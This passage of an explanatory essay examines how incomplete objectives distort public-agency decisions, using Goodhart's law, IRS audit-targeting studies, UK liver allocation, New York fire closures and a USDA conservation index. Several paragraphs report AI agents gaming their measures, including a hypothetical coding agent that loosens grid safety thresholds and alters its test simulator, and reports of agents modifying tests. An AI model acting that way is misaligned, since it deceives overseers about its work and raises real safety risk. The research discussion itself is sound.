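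The turning point depends on what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call sensitivity, roughly the utility gained per unit of resources put into an attribute. Here it is 1/*s* for speed and 1/*e* for care. At the start, a unit of effort is worth 0.5 in speed and 0.125 in care, so moving effort into speed helps. The two are equal at *s* = 5, and beyond that point, moving more effort into speed loses more utility from care than it gains from speed.

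The result can be different without diminishing returns. If utility were *s* + *e*, the public would be equally well off however the office split its effort, so neglecting care would do no harm. In the logarithmic case, an office told to maximise care alone would also do harm, because it would end up deciding nothing, so the problem is not specific to speed.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give an example in which a website ranks posts for its users. The site's designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the proxy includes only two of these four attributes. Whichever two it includes, utility eventually falls below its starting level.

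A pilot can therefore fail to reveal this problem. An office that tested its new objective only up to *s* = 5 would find that both the proxy and the public's utility had risen, and would have good reason to continue.

### Paying for what can be measured

Economists had already encountered the same problem with human workers. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) discussed a dispute over whether to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected such pay to make teachers work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers to neglect whatever the tests did not cover, such as encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

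In the model, a worker divides attention between tasks, and the employer can measure results in only some of them. Let *B*₁ be the value to the employer of a little more work on the measured task, *B*₂ the value of a little more on the unmeasured one, and *k* the amount of unmeasured work that the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured work. If measurement is exact, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus reduces to

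bonus per unit of measured work = *B*₁ − *kB*₂.

Suppose an hour of test preparation and an hour of other teaching are each worth 1. If each extra hour of test preparation displaces 0.6 hours of other teaching, the best bonus is 0.4. If it displaces a full hour, the best bonus is zero, even though the tests measure exactly what they are meant to. When the tasks help each other, the bonus should be larger than the measured work alone would justify. Noisy measurement lowers the best bonus when workers dislike risk.

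Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage beats any bonus proportional to measured output when the unmeasured task is essential and attention moves freely between tasks. They also cite earlier research that fits the theory, which found that electronics firms tended to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent agents, when individual performance was hard to measure.

The fixed wage works because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that workers like doing a certain amount of work and, up to that limit, are willing to divide it as the employer asks. That is true of many people, and a teacher on a salary will still encourage curiosity, but it is not true of any software. An optimiser puts no effort into care unless care raises its score, so an agency cannot solve the problem by weakening its reward. The agency has to include care in the objective, constrain the software or keep that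 part of the work for its staff. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest similar measures for people, such as using constraints in place of incentives and putting easily measured tasks in separate jobs from those that are hard to measure. A contractor who keeps a share of the savings has incentives closer to the optimiser's than to the salaried teacher's.

### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

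The regressional variant comes from noise. Suppose a tax authority ranks returns by estimated unpaid tax, and each estimate is the true amount plus a random error. Returns rank at the top partly because the true amount is large and partly because the error is. If true amounts and errors both follow a normal distribution with the same spread, a return estimated at £10,000 above average will on average be only £5,000 above. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says this variant seems the easiest to beat, by using Bayes's rule to discount the estimates. Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable. Both are right, because the authority can correct its forecast of what the audits will bring in, but halving every estimate's distance from the average doesn't change the ranking.

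With noise of this kind, selecting harder gives disappointing results but does no harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the result depends heavily on how common very large errors are. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it damages the goal. The law is more likely to hold when errors have a long tail, meaning that extreme values are relatively common. If huge errors are far more common than huge tax debts, a tax authority that audits only the very top of its list will mostly audit cases that are there because of errors.

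In the extremal variant, the measure and the goal are related in the ordinary range but not at the extremes. A permit office that cuts its average decision time from 40 days to 20 may just be clearing a queue, with decisions as good as before. Cutting the time from 20 days to two may require staff to stop reading the plans. Records from the years when decisions took 20 to 40 days would not show this risk.

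The causal variant arises when an agency changes the measure without changing the goal. For example, upheld complaints may be a fair sign of harm, but if the county removes the complaint form from its website, complaints fall while the harm continues. In a less obvious version, the measure and the goal share a common cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a language model's answers, where length may correlate with quality because informative answers tend to be longer. Rewarding length then produces longer answers that are no better. Similarly, an agency that required long notes from everyone because its best caseworkers wrote them could get longer notes without better casework.

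The adversarial variant requires somebody else with different aims. A builder who learns that the permit formula penalises works covering much of a plot can split one project into two applications. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who, in 1989, gave her pupils answers to the statewide tests to improve her own rating. Software might also game its measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes the models it tested as too weak for this to be likely, but warns that later ones might do it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, cite recent reports of AI agents modifying the tests that measured their code.

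The four categories overlap, and not everyone accepts them. A forum post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, argues that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional variant does not seem to be what Goodhart was talking about. The second objection has some merit, because Goodhart wrote about pressure destroying a relationship, whereas regressional error is present before any pressure is applied. The categories are still useful to an agency because the remedies differ; discounting estimates, for example, does not stop a builder from splitting applications.

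### Does the theorem apply to a government office?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem is about systems that keep searching for ways to raise their score, and many government systems don't optimise anything. The permit formula only compares a score with 0.5, and processing a million applications doesn't move it any closer to neglecting the stream to save money. Applying a bad rule widely can do great harm even without optimisation.

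Even if the software does not search for ways to increase savings, a manager may do so by reviewing the savings every quarter and then moving the cut-off, shortening the evidence rules or dropping a check. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, selection by a fixed threshold is also enough to produce the regressional and extremal variants of Goodhart's law. So although a simple formula will not itself drive the omitted value to its floor, it is not necessarily immune to these problems.

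Laws and budgets set minimums that limit how far optimisation can cut what the objective omits. If a statute required the office in the example to spend at least two units on care, optimisation could raise *s* no higher than 8, where the public's utility is 2.77, the same as at the start. With a minimum of three units, utility would end at 3.04, and the incomplete objective would have done some good. But minimums protect only what someone thought to include, and the permit office has none for the stream. No real county will reach the mathematical limit implied by "arbitrarily low", though a stream can become as dirty as it will ever get well before then.

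The model also assumes fixed resources, while agencies automate partly to get more out of what they have. If automation doubled the office's effective effort to 20 units, it could put 18 into speed and two into care and reach a utility of 3.58, better than the best split of the original ten. The public would be worse off than at the start only if care fell below about 0.8 units. An automated office can therefore neglect care and still leave people better off on balance, at least for a time, though an even split of the 20 units would give a higher utility of 4.61.

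A harder problem in applying the model to public-sector systems is that it has one person with one utility function. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that the useful question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs. In the example, a builder who gives care a tenth of the weight of speed would prefer *s* to be about 9.1, which already leaves the public worse off. LaCroix's case is predictive policing, where the communities most affected have the least opportunity to correct the system. A fuller objective does not settle such a conflict, because somebody still has to choose the weights.

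The theorem applies much better to a system that can find new ways to act than to a fixed rule. An agency also can't use it to predict when pursuing the objective harder will start to make the result worse. The agency can find out whether a particular scheme has passed that point, its *s* = 5, only by measuring what the objective leaves out.

### Stopping early, updating and penalising change

The simplest remedy is to stop in time, at *s* = 5 in the example. The proxy is still rising at that point, so someone also has to look at care to know when to stop.

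The second remedy is to update the proxy as the situation changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that an agency can choose the attributes with the highest sensitivity, optimise those for a while, then reassess and choose again. If the steps are small enough, each round is certain to improve utility. The guarantee assumes that the robot wastes nothing, so that whatever it takes from an unmentioned attribute goes into a mentioned one. Without this assumption, the robot might ruin the stream for a negligible gain in speed, and the only safe policy would be to switch it off at once.

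The reviews also have to keep pace with the system. If the office's software adds one unit of speed between reviews, going from two to three, four and then five, the reviewers can stop it or add care to the objective. If it adds four units between reviews, it reaches six at the first review, when utility has fallen only to 3.18 and still looks far better than at the start. By the next review, the software has spent all ten units on speed.

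A third approach leaves the proxy incomplete but penalises changes to attributes it omits. The strictest version forbids any such change, so utility cannot fall, but in this example it cannot rise either, because the only way to increase speed is to take effort from care. A softer version applies a penalty for each unit of care the software removes. With a penalty of 0.2 per unit, the software maximises ln *s* − 0.2(*s* − 2) and stops at *s* = 5. If the penalty is halved, it continues all the way to *s* = 10. To choose the right penalty, the office must know roughly what care is worth, and an office that knew this could have included care in the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that it is difficult to make a system avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

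If an agency could both hold the unmentioned attributes constant and keep revising the proxy, it would eventually reach the best possible state. Each round would trade the attribute with the highest sensitivity against the one with the lowest, until all the sensitivities were equal. In practice, holding the attributes constant and revising the proxy repeatedly are each hard to do, even separately.

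### When the system becomes more capable

Marklund and colleagues study what happens when an increasingly capable system pursues a fixed objective. They look at consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes, rather than objectives that score actions, for example by how closely they imitate a person's. In their example, a coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid, and its score depends on the number of outages and whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The score improves, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. The operator could forbid both tricks after discovering them, but could not list every other trick in advance.

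An incompetent agent would have been harmless here, since it could not have written code that anyone accepted. Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as a result below a safety threshold, which they place no higher than what the best uninformed behaviour would achieve. They then prove a minimum for the information about the designer's wishes that a safe objective must contain:

information in bits ≥ *D* / *p*.

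Here *p* is the highest chance, averaged over the situations the agent might face, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. *D* measures the gap between the safety threshold and the result of optimising an arbitrary objective. If the threshold is 0.5 and an arbitrary objective yields about 0.01, *D* is about 2.3 bits. The minimum is then less than five bits in a tiny world where *p* is one half, but 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, if *p* is one in a billion. Marklund and colleagues have in mind millions or billions of terabytes for their coding agent.

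The bound therefore matters little for software that can only grant or refuse a permit, but a good deal for an agent with broad access to an agency's computer systems. It also rests on the strong assumption that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by letting the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between them, and argue that the requirement probably stays enormous. Real values are more orderly than that, since someone who objects to pollution in one stream will usually object to it in the next.

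They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can convey, some proxy, optimised to a limited degree, will do better than uninformed behaviour. Developers already impose such limits by stopping training early or penalising a system for straying far from an earlier version of itself. The theorem shows that a suitable combination of proxy and limit exists, but not how to find it. Such limits also sacrifice some of the benefit, which is why Marklund and colleagues suggest research on systems that keep learning people's preferences while they work.

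### Limiting what the system decides

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) asks how much to delegate to an AI whose aims are unknown. The AI chooses who receives a treatment that helps some people and harms others. Each person helped counts +1, each person harmed −1 and each person left untreated 0. The designer knows what share of each group would benefit, but not which individuals. To limit the AI, the designer can fix the number of people it treats in each group or restrict how informative its data can be.

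Suppose 400 of 900 patients would benefit from treatment, and an AI with unlimited information must choose 400 to treat. An aligned AI helps 400 people and a hostile one harms 400. A cautious designer who gives the worst case a weight of 5/8 values using the AI at −100, which is worse than treating nobody.

Now suppose the designer gives the AI only data that can never single out a group of patients in which fewer than a third would benefit, and has it treat 150 patients. An aligned AI can still help all 150. A hostile AI can harm at most 100 and must help the other 50, for a total of −50. The designer's weighted value is now +25, so delegation is worthwhile.

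Limiting the number of cases is not enough by itself. With unrestricted data, each unit of best-case gain comes with a unit of worst-case loss, so a lower number reduces how much can be gained or lost without making a good result more likely. HMRC set a limit of this kind when it restarted with 50 enquiries a week. This bounded the damage while staff checked the new process, but could not by itself make any single enquiry more likely to be right.

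Fudenberg and Liang also find that a designer should delegate first where the baseline is closest to the point of indifference, which is 50% when a harm counts as much as a benefit. In their example, treatment works for 44% of patients aged 18 to 39, 70% of those aged 40 to 75 and 10% of those over 75. As the designer becomes more cautious, they take the oldest group away from the AI first and the youngest last. Treating nobody over 75 is already right 90% of the time, and the designer has less room to guard against a hostile choice for that group.

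The restriction on data is the hardest part to put into practice. The designer has to know how informative a set of records could be without knowing how the records relate to the outcome, and Fudenberg and Liang leave open how to derive such limits from real data. Their worst case is an AI that seeks harm, whereas software with an incomplete objective usually just ignores what the objective omits, so the limits are stricter than most agencies would need. But the model's payoffs count only whether the treatment helped the person who received it, so neither limit would account for side effects such as a polluted stream.

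## How much do decisions change when the target changes?

Formal models of incomplete objectives predict that the wrong target can do harm, but not how much. To measure the effect, a researcher has to keep the data fixed, change only the target and compare who gets selected. Few agencies have records that allow this, because they know the outcomes only for people selected under the old target. For example, a tax authority that never audits restaurant owners can't learn from its records how much tax they evade.

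The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) avoids this problem by auditing a random sample of tax returns almost line by line through its National Research Program. Two research teams working with the Treasury and the IRS used nearly 72,000 of these audits, from 2010 to 2014. Because they had the result for every return in the sample, they could simulate what audits would have found under each target.

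### Predicting an error or predicting an amount

Suppose one tax return has a 95% chance of containing an error, typically worth $1,500 in tax, and another has a 40% chance of understating tax by $30,000. A classification model, which predicts whether a return contains an error, ranks the first return higher. A regression model, which predicts the amount of missing tax, ranks the second higher because its expected amount is $12,000, compared with $1,425 for the first.

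The IRS has historically used classification. Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, compared the two targets, defining an error as more than $200 of understated tax. Each model picked the 0.644% of taxpayers it ranked highest, about 1,125,000 people a year, which matched the average audit rate at the time. The table gives the results for a random forest, a type of model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. The last column is a benchmark no agency could reach, because it assumes the IRS already knows every true amount. The cost per audit is the total cost divided by the number of audits.

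| | Predicts an error | Predicts the amount | Knows the true amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing tax found | $3.05 billion | $10.22 billion | $29.40 billion |
| Cost to the IRS | $0.08 billion | $0.50 billion | $0.33 billion |
| Tax found, less cost | $2.97 billion | $9.72 billion | $29.07 billion |
| Cost per audit | about $70 | about $440 | about $290 |
| Audits that find no significant error | 3.5% | 23.3% | 0% |

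Changing the target also changed who was selected. The model that predicted errors selected mostly people with lower-middle and middle incomes, and nobody from the highest-earning fifth of taxpayers. When the model predicted the amount of missing tax instead, the audit rate rose almost steadily with income. This matches the distribution of missing tax more closely, because in the random audits both the share of returns with errors and the average amount missing were highest among the top tenth of earners. Errors on simpler returns may be easier to predict, which would lead a model trained to predict errors to select those returns more often.

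Using a more powerful model to predict the wrong target made the results worse. An older, simpler method, similar to the one the IRS has used, also predicted errors but found $6.07 billion, twice as much as the random forest. The random forest was better at predicting errors, and only 3.5% of its audits found nothing significant, compared with 12.8% for the older method. But it chose returns whose errors were likely to exist but small.

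Black and colleagues also tried keeping the error target and adding fairness rules. When they trained the random forest to catch the same proportion of non-compliant taxpayers at every income level, the tax found fell to $0.69 billion. Requiring that the audit rate never fall as income rises reduced the tax found only slightly, to $3.00 billion, but this was still far below the $10.22 billion found with the other target.

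The better target raised efficiency by some measures and lowered it by others. Tax found, net of audit costs, more than tripled. But the cost per audit rose about sixfold, and the number of audits that found no significant error rose from about 39,000 to about 262,000. An agency that judged its auditors by how often they found an error would have recorded a decline. The extra fruitless audits also burden people who did nothing wrong, though the IRS would have gained about $30,000 for each one.

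### A fixed budget

The comparison changes if the IRS has a fixed amount of money rather than a fixed number of audits. Black and colleagues set the budget at $125 million, their estimate of average annual spending on audits. If the IRS works down each list until the money runs out, it finds $3.7 billion with the error target and only $2.2 billion with the amount target. The better target does worse here because it selects expensive audits, and the IRS can afford few of them.

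The IRS could instead rank returns by the predicted gain per dollar of audit cost. Audits chosen this way find $19.0 billion with the error target and $21.1 billion with the amount target, but both targets select lower-income taxpayers almost exclusively. The researchers estimate that audits of the highest earners can cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits. Dividing by cost also changes the objective, and here it largely cancelled the better target's effect on who was audited.

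The cheap audits cost little partly because the IRS chooses to conduct them by post and treat a failure to reply as an admission, much as HMRC ended payments to families who did not answer its letter. In one study of postal audits of a tax credit for low-paid workers, up to 75% ended in a finding against the taxpayer because the letter could not be delivered, the taxpayer did not reply or the reply was insufficient. Establishing whether each of these people qualified would cost more, and some of their cases would probably rank lower as a result.

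### Tax credits or all missing tax

That credit, the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), is the largest cash support programme for poor households in the United States. The IRS's main programme for auditing EITC claimants targets people who overclaimed refundable credits, which the government pays even to those who owe no tax. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) asked what would happen if the programme targeted all missing tax instead. Both targets are dollar amounts, so this change is separate from the choice between targeting errors and targeting amounts.

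The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from names and neighbourhoods. They checked the method against records of self-reported race. They estimate that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Among EITC claimants, it audited about 3.00% of Black taxpayers and 1.04% of others in the 2014 tax year.

The table shows the results each target would have produced at the same overall audit rate, 1.45% of EITC claimants. The cost per audit depends on the mix of returns audited, because the IRS spends an average of $369.70 auditing an EITC return with substantial business income and $23.09 auditing any other EITC return.

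| Returns ranked by | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Missing tax found | Total cost | Cost per audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $2.30 billion | $13 million | about $33 |
| Predicted missing tax of all kinds | 0.45% | 1.71% | $4.11 billion | $134 million | about $344 |
| True credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | $3.98 billion | $23 million | about $55 |
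| True missing tax of all kinds | 0.74% | 1.63% | $8.86 billion | $99 million | about $250 |

The broader target reverses the racial gap. The EITC claimants who owe the most are business owners who hide so much income that they appear to qualify for the credit. They are disproportionately not Black. A model that targets only overclaimed credits ranks their returns low because the credit is a small part of what they owe. It ranks returns that wrongly claim a child higher, and this error appears on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of others'. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that lower marriage rates among Black Americans contribute to this difference, together with rules that stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if they help to support them.

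The target explains only part of the gap. If the IRS knew every true overclaim and selected audits on this target, it would audit 2.31% of Black claimants instead of the 3.00% it actually audited. Uneven data may explain some of the rest. The IRS uses birth records to check claims for children, and the records for children on Black taxpayers' returns more often lack the father's details.

The better target would have increased the tax found, after costs, by about $1.7 billion a year. About nine in ten audits would have found missing tax under either target. But the average return on each dollar spent would have fallen from about $177 to $31, so an agency that managed its audits by that measure would keep the narrower target. It would do so even though the extra $121 million of spending would bring in an extra $1.8 billion, or $15 per dollar. At the much higher costs of the random audits,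 the return on that extra spending would still be about $6 per dollar.

The IRS has reasons to watch credits closely. Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits* puts the EITC's improper payment rate at 32% in 2022, up from 24% in 2020, and notes that many improper claims are honest mistakes. But Elzayn and colleagues point out that Congress does not require the IRS to prioritize overclaimed credits over other missing tax.

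### What past audits can't show

Both tax studies count the tax that auditors found, before appeals and whether or not the IRS collected it. The random audits were also more thorough than ordinary ones, which examine only a few items. The random audits still missed some evasion by the richest taxpayers, so the simulations may understate the gain from auditing this group.

The returns for 2010 to 2014 came from taxpayers responding to the old system, so they also can't show how people would react to a new target. If the IRS focused less on credits, more people might overclaim them, and business owners who expected an audit might report more income or hide it better.

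The IRS would also need people able to do the work. It lost 25–40% of its examiners for in-person audits between 2010 and 2019, compared with 15% of those who audit by post, and retraining postal examiners to audit company accounts takes time. When Elzayn and colleagues kept the number of business audits at its existing level, the broader target selected more Black taxpayers than before, though still fewer than the credit target did. Changing the target could also change the cost to taxpayers, which the researchers put at an average of $643 in time and fees for a postal audit and $4,431 for a visit from an examiner. Auditing more businesses by post might reduce both this cost and the IRS's, and the agency has said it plans to study the idea.

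According to a University of Chicago Law School news item, the findings on race led Democratic lawmakers and others to press the IRS to spend some of its new funding on the problem.

### Medical spending in place of illness

Both tax studies build on earlier research in American health care. Health systems were choosing patients for extra help using a commercial score that predicted the cost of each patient's care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The American health system spends less on Black patients than on White patients with the same illnesses, so a model can predict spending accurately and still underestimate Black patients' need.

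Removing this disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected for help from 17.7% to 46.5%. That estimate came from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, so it measures the size of the bias rather than the effect of any particular new target. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a score that combined predicted health with predicted spending, which reduced their measure of the bias by 84%.

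A score trained partly on health should predict spending a little less well, so a health plan that judged it on spending might find it less efficient. If the purpose is to find the sickest patients, the new score is more efficient. But old medical records can't show whether the newly selected patients would benefit from the extra help, because a programme doesn't always help the sickest patients most.

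Finding that out takes a trial. Liu and colleagues describe one in which Georgia State University raised its graduation rate by 7 percentage points with an advising scheme based on student data. By contrast, an observational study of a Wisconsin system that predicts which pupils will drop out suggested it had little or no effect on the pupils.

### Five years of survival

Since 2018 the UK has offered most livers from deceased donors to patients nationally, in the order of their Transplant Benefit Score. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* says that the service expected the new system to increase the years of life gained from transplants and reduce deaths on the waiting list. For each patient, the score is

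expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant,

but it counts only the next five years.

The five-year limit penalises young patients. Suppose a 30-year-old would live for 4.6 of the next five years with a transplant and 3.6 without one, while a 60-year-old would live for 4.4 and 2.4. The score is the difference, 1.0 for the younger patient and 2.0 for the older, so the older patient gets the liver. If the 30-year-old would eventually gain 34 years of life and the 60-year-old 12, this ranking is wrong for a scheme that aims to maximise years of life.

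Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, report that a patient group had warned the service about this in 2015, three years before the score came into use. The developers had chosen five years because data for longer periods were not readily available. The limit also means that the first term of the score, expected survival with a transplant, hardly varies. About 85% of recipients survive for five years, so the term comes to about 4.5 years for most groups of patients. The ranking therefore depends mainly on need, meaning how soon each patient would die without a transplant, although the score was designed to measure benefit.

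A liver specialist in Birmingham told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that patients under 45 could not score high enough to get priority for a transplant, however ill they were. According to agediscrimination.info, younger patients were waiting an average of 156 days longer than those over 60. *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia, Webb and colleagues, 2024) found that the score had redirected livers from younger to older patients, but had also equalised the death rate across ages and reduced short-term deaths on the waiting list.

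Those last two results are a serious argument for the score. Someone who thinks every patient should have the same chance of surviving the wait could reasonably defend it. But the service justified the scheme partly by the years of life it would gain, which a five-year limit measures badly.

In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, published in *The Lancet*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) criticised a separate problem affecting patients with cancer. Narayanan and colleagues explain that the model of survival without a transplant predicted that a patient with cancer would live longer than an otherwise identical patient without it. The developers had fitted separate models to the two groups, using different data sources, which may be why nobody noticed. In the scheme's first three years, excluding its suspension during the pandemic, patients with cancer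 rarely received a liver through the score. A longer time limit alone would not have corrected this, because the survival estimate was wrong.

Some clinicians disputed the criticism. According to a reader's comment on the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, 2023) replies that young patients with cancer tend to have more stable livers and do poorly after an early transplant, because the cancer returns. This would justify giving some of them lower priority, but it would not make the prediction about otherwise identical patients more plausible.

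The service updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022 to correct the bias against cancer patients, but kept the five-year limit. By March 2025 it was reviewing the whole scheme, and British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited patients to give their views. A new version of the allocation policy took effect in October 2025, but the changes it lists concern split livers and the number of livers accepted at one time, not the score. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin* has since announced that the review is complete and that Ian Rowe, who co-wrote both critiques, will help lead its implementation.

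A longer time limit would probably lower efficiency measured by deaths on the waiting list, because some livers would go to younger patients who could have survived longer without one. It should raise efficiency measured by years of life gained. Past data can't show how large either effect would be. Before the launch, researchers simulated allocation by need, by expected survival after a transplant and by the difference between the two. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that allocation by the difference did best on both measures. But simulations can't show how long a 30-year-old who received a liver in 2018 will actually live. A longer limit would have to rely on forecasts, and errors in them could affect who gets a liver.

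### Response times and fire stations

In the 1970s New York City used computer models from the RAND Corporation, a think tank, to decide which fire stations it could close. The Markup describes this, drawing on Joe Flood's book *The Fires*. The city had previously judged stations by measures such as deaths and the value of damaged property. RAND's models relied on response time, the interval between the alert and a fire engine's arrival.

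Response time is a reasonable proxy for part of a firefighter's job, but it doesn't count the time needed to find a way into a building and rescue the people inside, or the work of checking hydrants. The models predicted that the city could close 34 of its busiest stations, many of them in the South Bronx, without making fire protection much worse. Over the decade, 44 census tracts in that area lost more than half their housing to fire and abandonment.

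People dispute how much of this the models caused. Flood treats them as the crucial factor. Others blamed tenants, or landlords who burned their own buildings for the insurance money. The fire department attributed less than 7% of the fires to arson, mostly in abandoned buildings. If its investigators could recognise arson, that counts against both of those explanations. But busy stations are the ones that get many calls, so fires near a closed station don't prove that closing it caused them. The losses also include abandoned housing, which fire may not explain. And officials made choices that can't be blamed on the models. They often ignored recommendations to close stations in politically influential areas, then cut further in places that had already lost stations.

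The evidence is also weaker than in the tax studies because it includes no comparison of different targets on the same city data. We therefore do not know whether a target based on deaths or damage would have saved less money. If the city had already decided how much to cut, it might have saved exactly as much under the better target by closing different stations. The damage avoided would be hard to estimate even with a good re-analysis of the old fire records, because the records contain only the fires that happened with the stations then open.

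## What happens to environmental impact when the objective leaves it out?

Environmental damage is easy to omit from an objective because, unlike a fire, which appears in a city's records, it often goes unrecorded by the agency that allowed it.

The stream near the invented permit office illustrates why. The harm is spread across many people. If muddy water costs each of 5,000 households downstream £2 a year, the total is £10,000, but nobody complains over £2. The harm is also slow, and silt may take longer to ruin a spawning ground than the two years over which the office predicts complaints. To measure it, the county would have to pay for water sampling before and after building works, while it already knows how long every decision took. The people harmed, such as anglers three miles downstream, also have no part in the decision, which is made between an applicant who wants a permit and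 an office that wants a short queue.

An agency can't use Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem to predict how much damage it will do by leaving environmental impact out of its objective. Better evidence comes from American farmland, where the government replaced a narrow environmental objective with a broader one and economists estimated the difference.

### Ranking farmland by environmental benefit

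The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) pays farmers to stop growing crops on environmentally sensitive land and plant grass or trees there, usually for 10 to 15 years. This Conservation Reserve Program covers 26.3 million acres and costs about $1.84 billion a year in rent, according to USDA's Farm Service Agency (2026), which runs the program.

Congress limits the Conservation Reserve Program by acreage. An official who cared only about reaching the limit could accept whichever eligible acres were easiest to enrol. In the early years, USDA filled most of the allowed acreage with land it chose mainly because the soil eroded easily. Since 1991 it has ranked offers by an Environmental Benefits Index, a fixed formula that adds up points for several kinds of benefit. Among the offers ranked this way, the score decides who gets a contract.

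The Farm Service Agency's *Conservation Reserve Program (CRP)* (2025) sets out the formula for one 2025 sign-up. The last column of the table applies it to an invented offer of 100 acres. The farmer will plant 90 acres with five native species and 10 acres with flowers for pollinators, and asks for 10% less than the maximum rent.

| Factor | What earns points | Possible points | Invented offer |
|---|---|---|---|
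| Wildlife | Varied native plants, pollinator habitat, land in a priority zone | 0–100 | 70 |
| Water quality | Land whose runoff or leaching threatens streams or drinking water | 0–100 | 65 |
| Soil | Land that erodes easily | 10–100 | 56 |
| Lasting benefit | Trees and other cover likely to outlive the contract | 0–50 | 2.5 |
| Air and carbon | Less dust, more stored carbon | 3–45 | 8.2 |
| Discount | Asking less than the maximum rent | 0–25 | 20 |
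| Total so far | | | 221.7 |

The native plants earn the full 50 points for cover, and the pollinator plot earns another 20. The land lies outside the wildlife priority zone, so it misses the 30 points given to land inside it. Its soil rates 14 on an erodibility scale, which a table converts to 56 points. The agency later adds points for a low rent per acre, but sets their value only after seeing every offer. The Secretary of Agriculture then chooses the cut-off. The 2026 sign-up used the same method, as the Farm Service Agency (2026) explained to farmers.

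The score depends heavily on what the farmer plants. If the land already had a single introduced species of grass and the farmer left it there, the total would fall to 149. The agency advises farmers to plant the highest-scoring mix, offer only the most sensitive parts of a field and ask its staff how to raise their score. Unlike a builder who splits an application to beat the permit formula, a farmer who splits a field to raise this score serves the programme's purpose, because the score includes the things the programme is meant to protect.

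The weights are still debatable. Carbon storage can earn at most 10 of the 395 environmental points. A 10% discount on rent earns about as many points as setting aside a tenth of the land for pollinators, not counting the further points the agency adds for low rent.

### What the broader objective was worth

In *Economic Valuation of Environmental Benefits and the Targeting of Conservation Programs*, the USDA economists Feather, Hellerstein and Hansen estimated how much the index improved the public's enjoyment of the countryside. They valued outdoor recreation partly because the money people spend to reach it shows what it is worth to them.

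The economists started with the 34 million acres in the programme in 1992, most of which USDA had chosen because of erosion. They then used the 1997 version of the index to pick another 34 million acres from the eligible land that farmers seemed likely to offer. The table gives the yearly benefits reported in the chapter *Applications of Nonmarket Valuation in Land Use Policy*.

| | Actual land, 1992 | Land chosen by the index | Change |
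|---|---|---|---|
| Freshwater recreation | $36 million | $129 million | +255% |
| Wildlife viewing | $348 million | $635 million | +83% |
| Pheasant hunting | $80 million | $70 million | −13% |
| Total | $464 million | $834 million | +80% |

Most of the gain came from selecting land closer to people. The index awarded points for the number of people whose water or air would improve. On the selected land, an acre in the north-east produced wildlife-viewing benefits worth about $39 a year, compared with less than 50 cents in the Pacific and mountain states. The net shift between regions was only about 1.3 million acres, but selection also shifted towards land nearer towns within each region. Pheasant hunters were worse off, mostly in the northern plains and the north-east.

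The simulation held acreage constant but not cost. The economists acknowledge that land near towns may be more expensive to rent. The gain of $370 million is about $11 an acre, so these three activities alone would have made the index worthwhile unless it raised the average rent by more than that. The estimate also counts only recreational benefits. A rare bird on a remote prairie adds almost nothing to it, though the index would give some credit for the bird's habitat.

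The simulated index could also be more selective than the real one. In 2026 farmers offered nearly 2.5 million acres across all the programme's sign-ups, and the acreage cap left room for 2.2 million, according to the Farm Service Agency. When an agency can reject only about an eighth of the land offered, even an excellent ranking has little effect on which fields it gets, though the ranking can still influence what farmers plant on them.

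### Land that no one would have farmed

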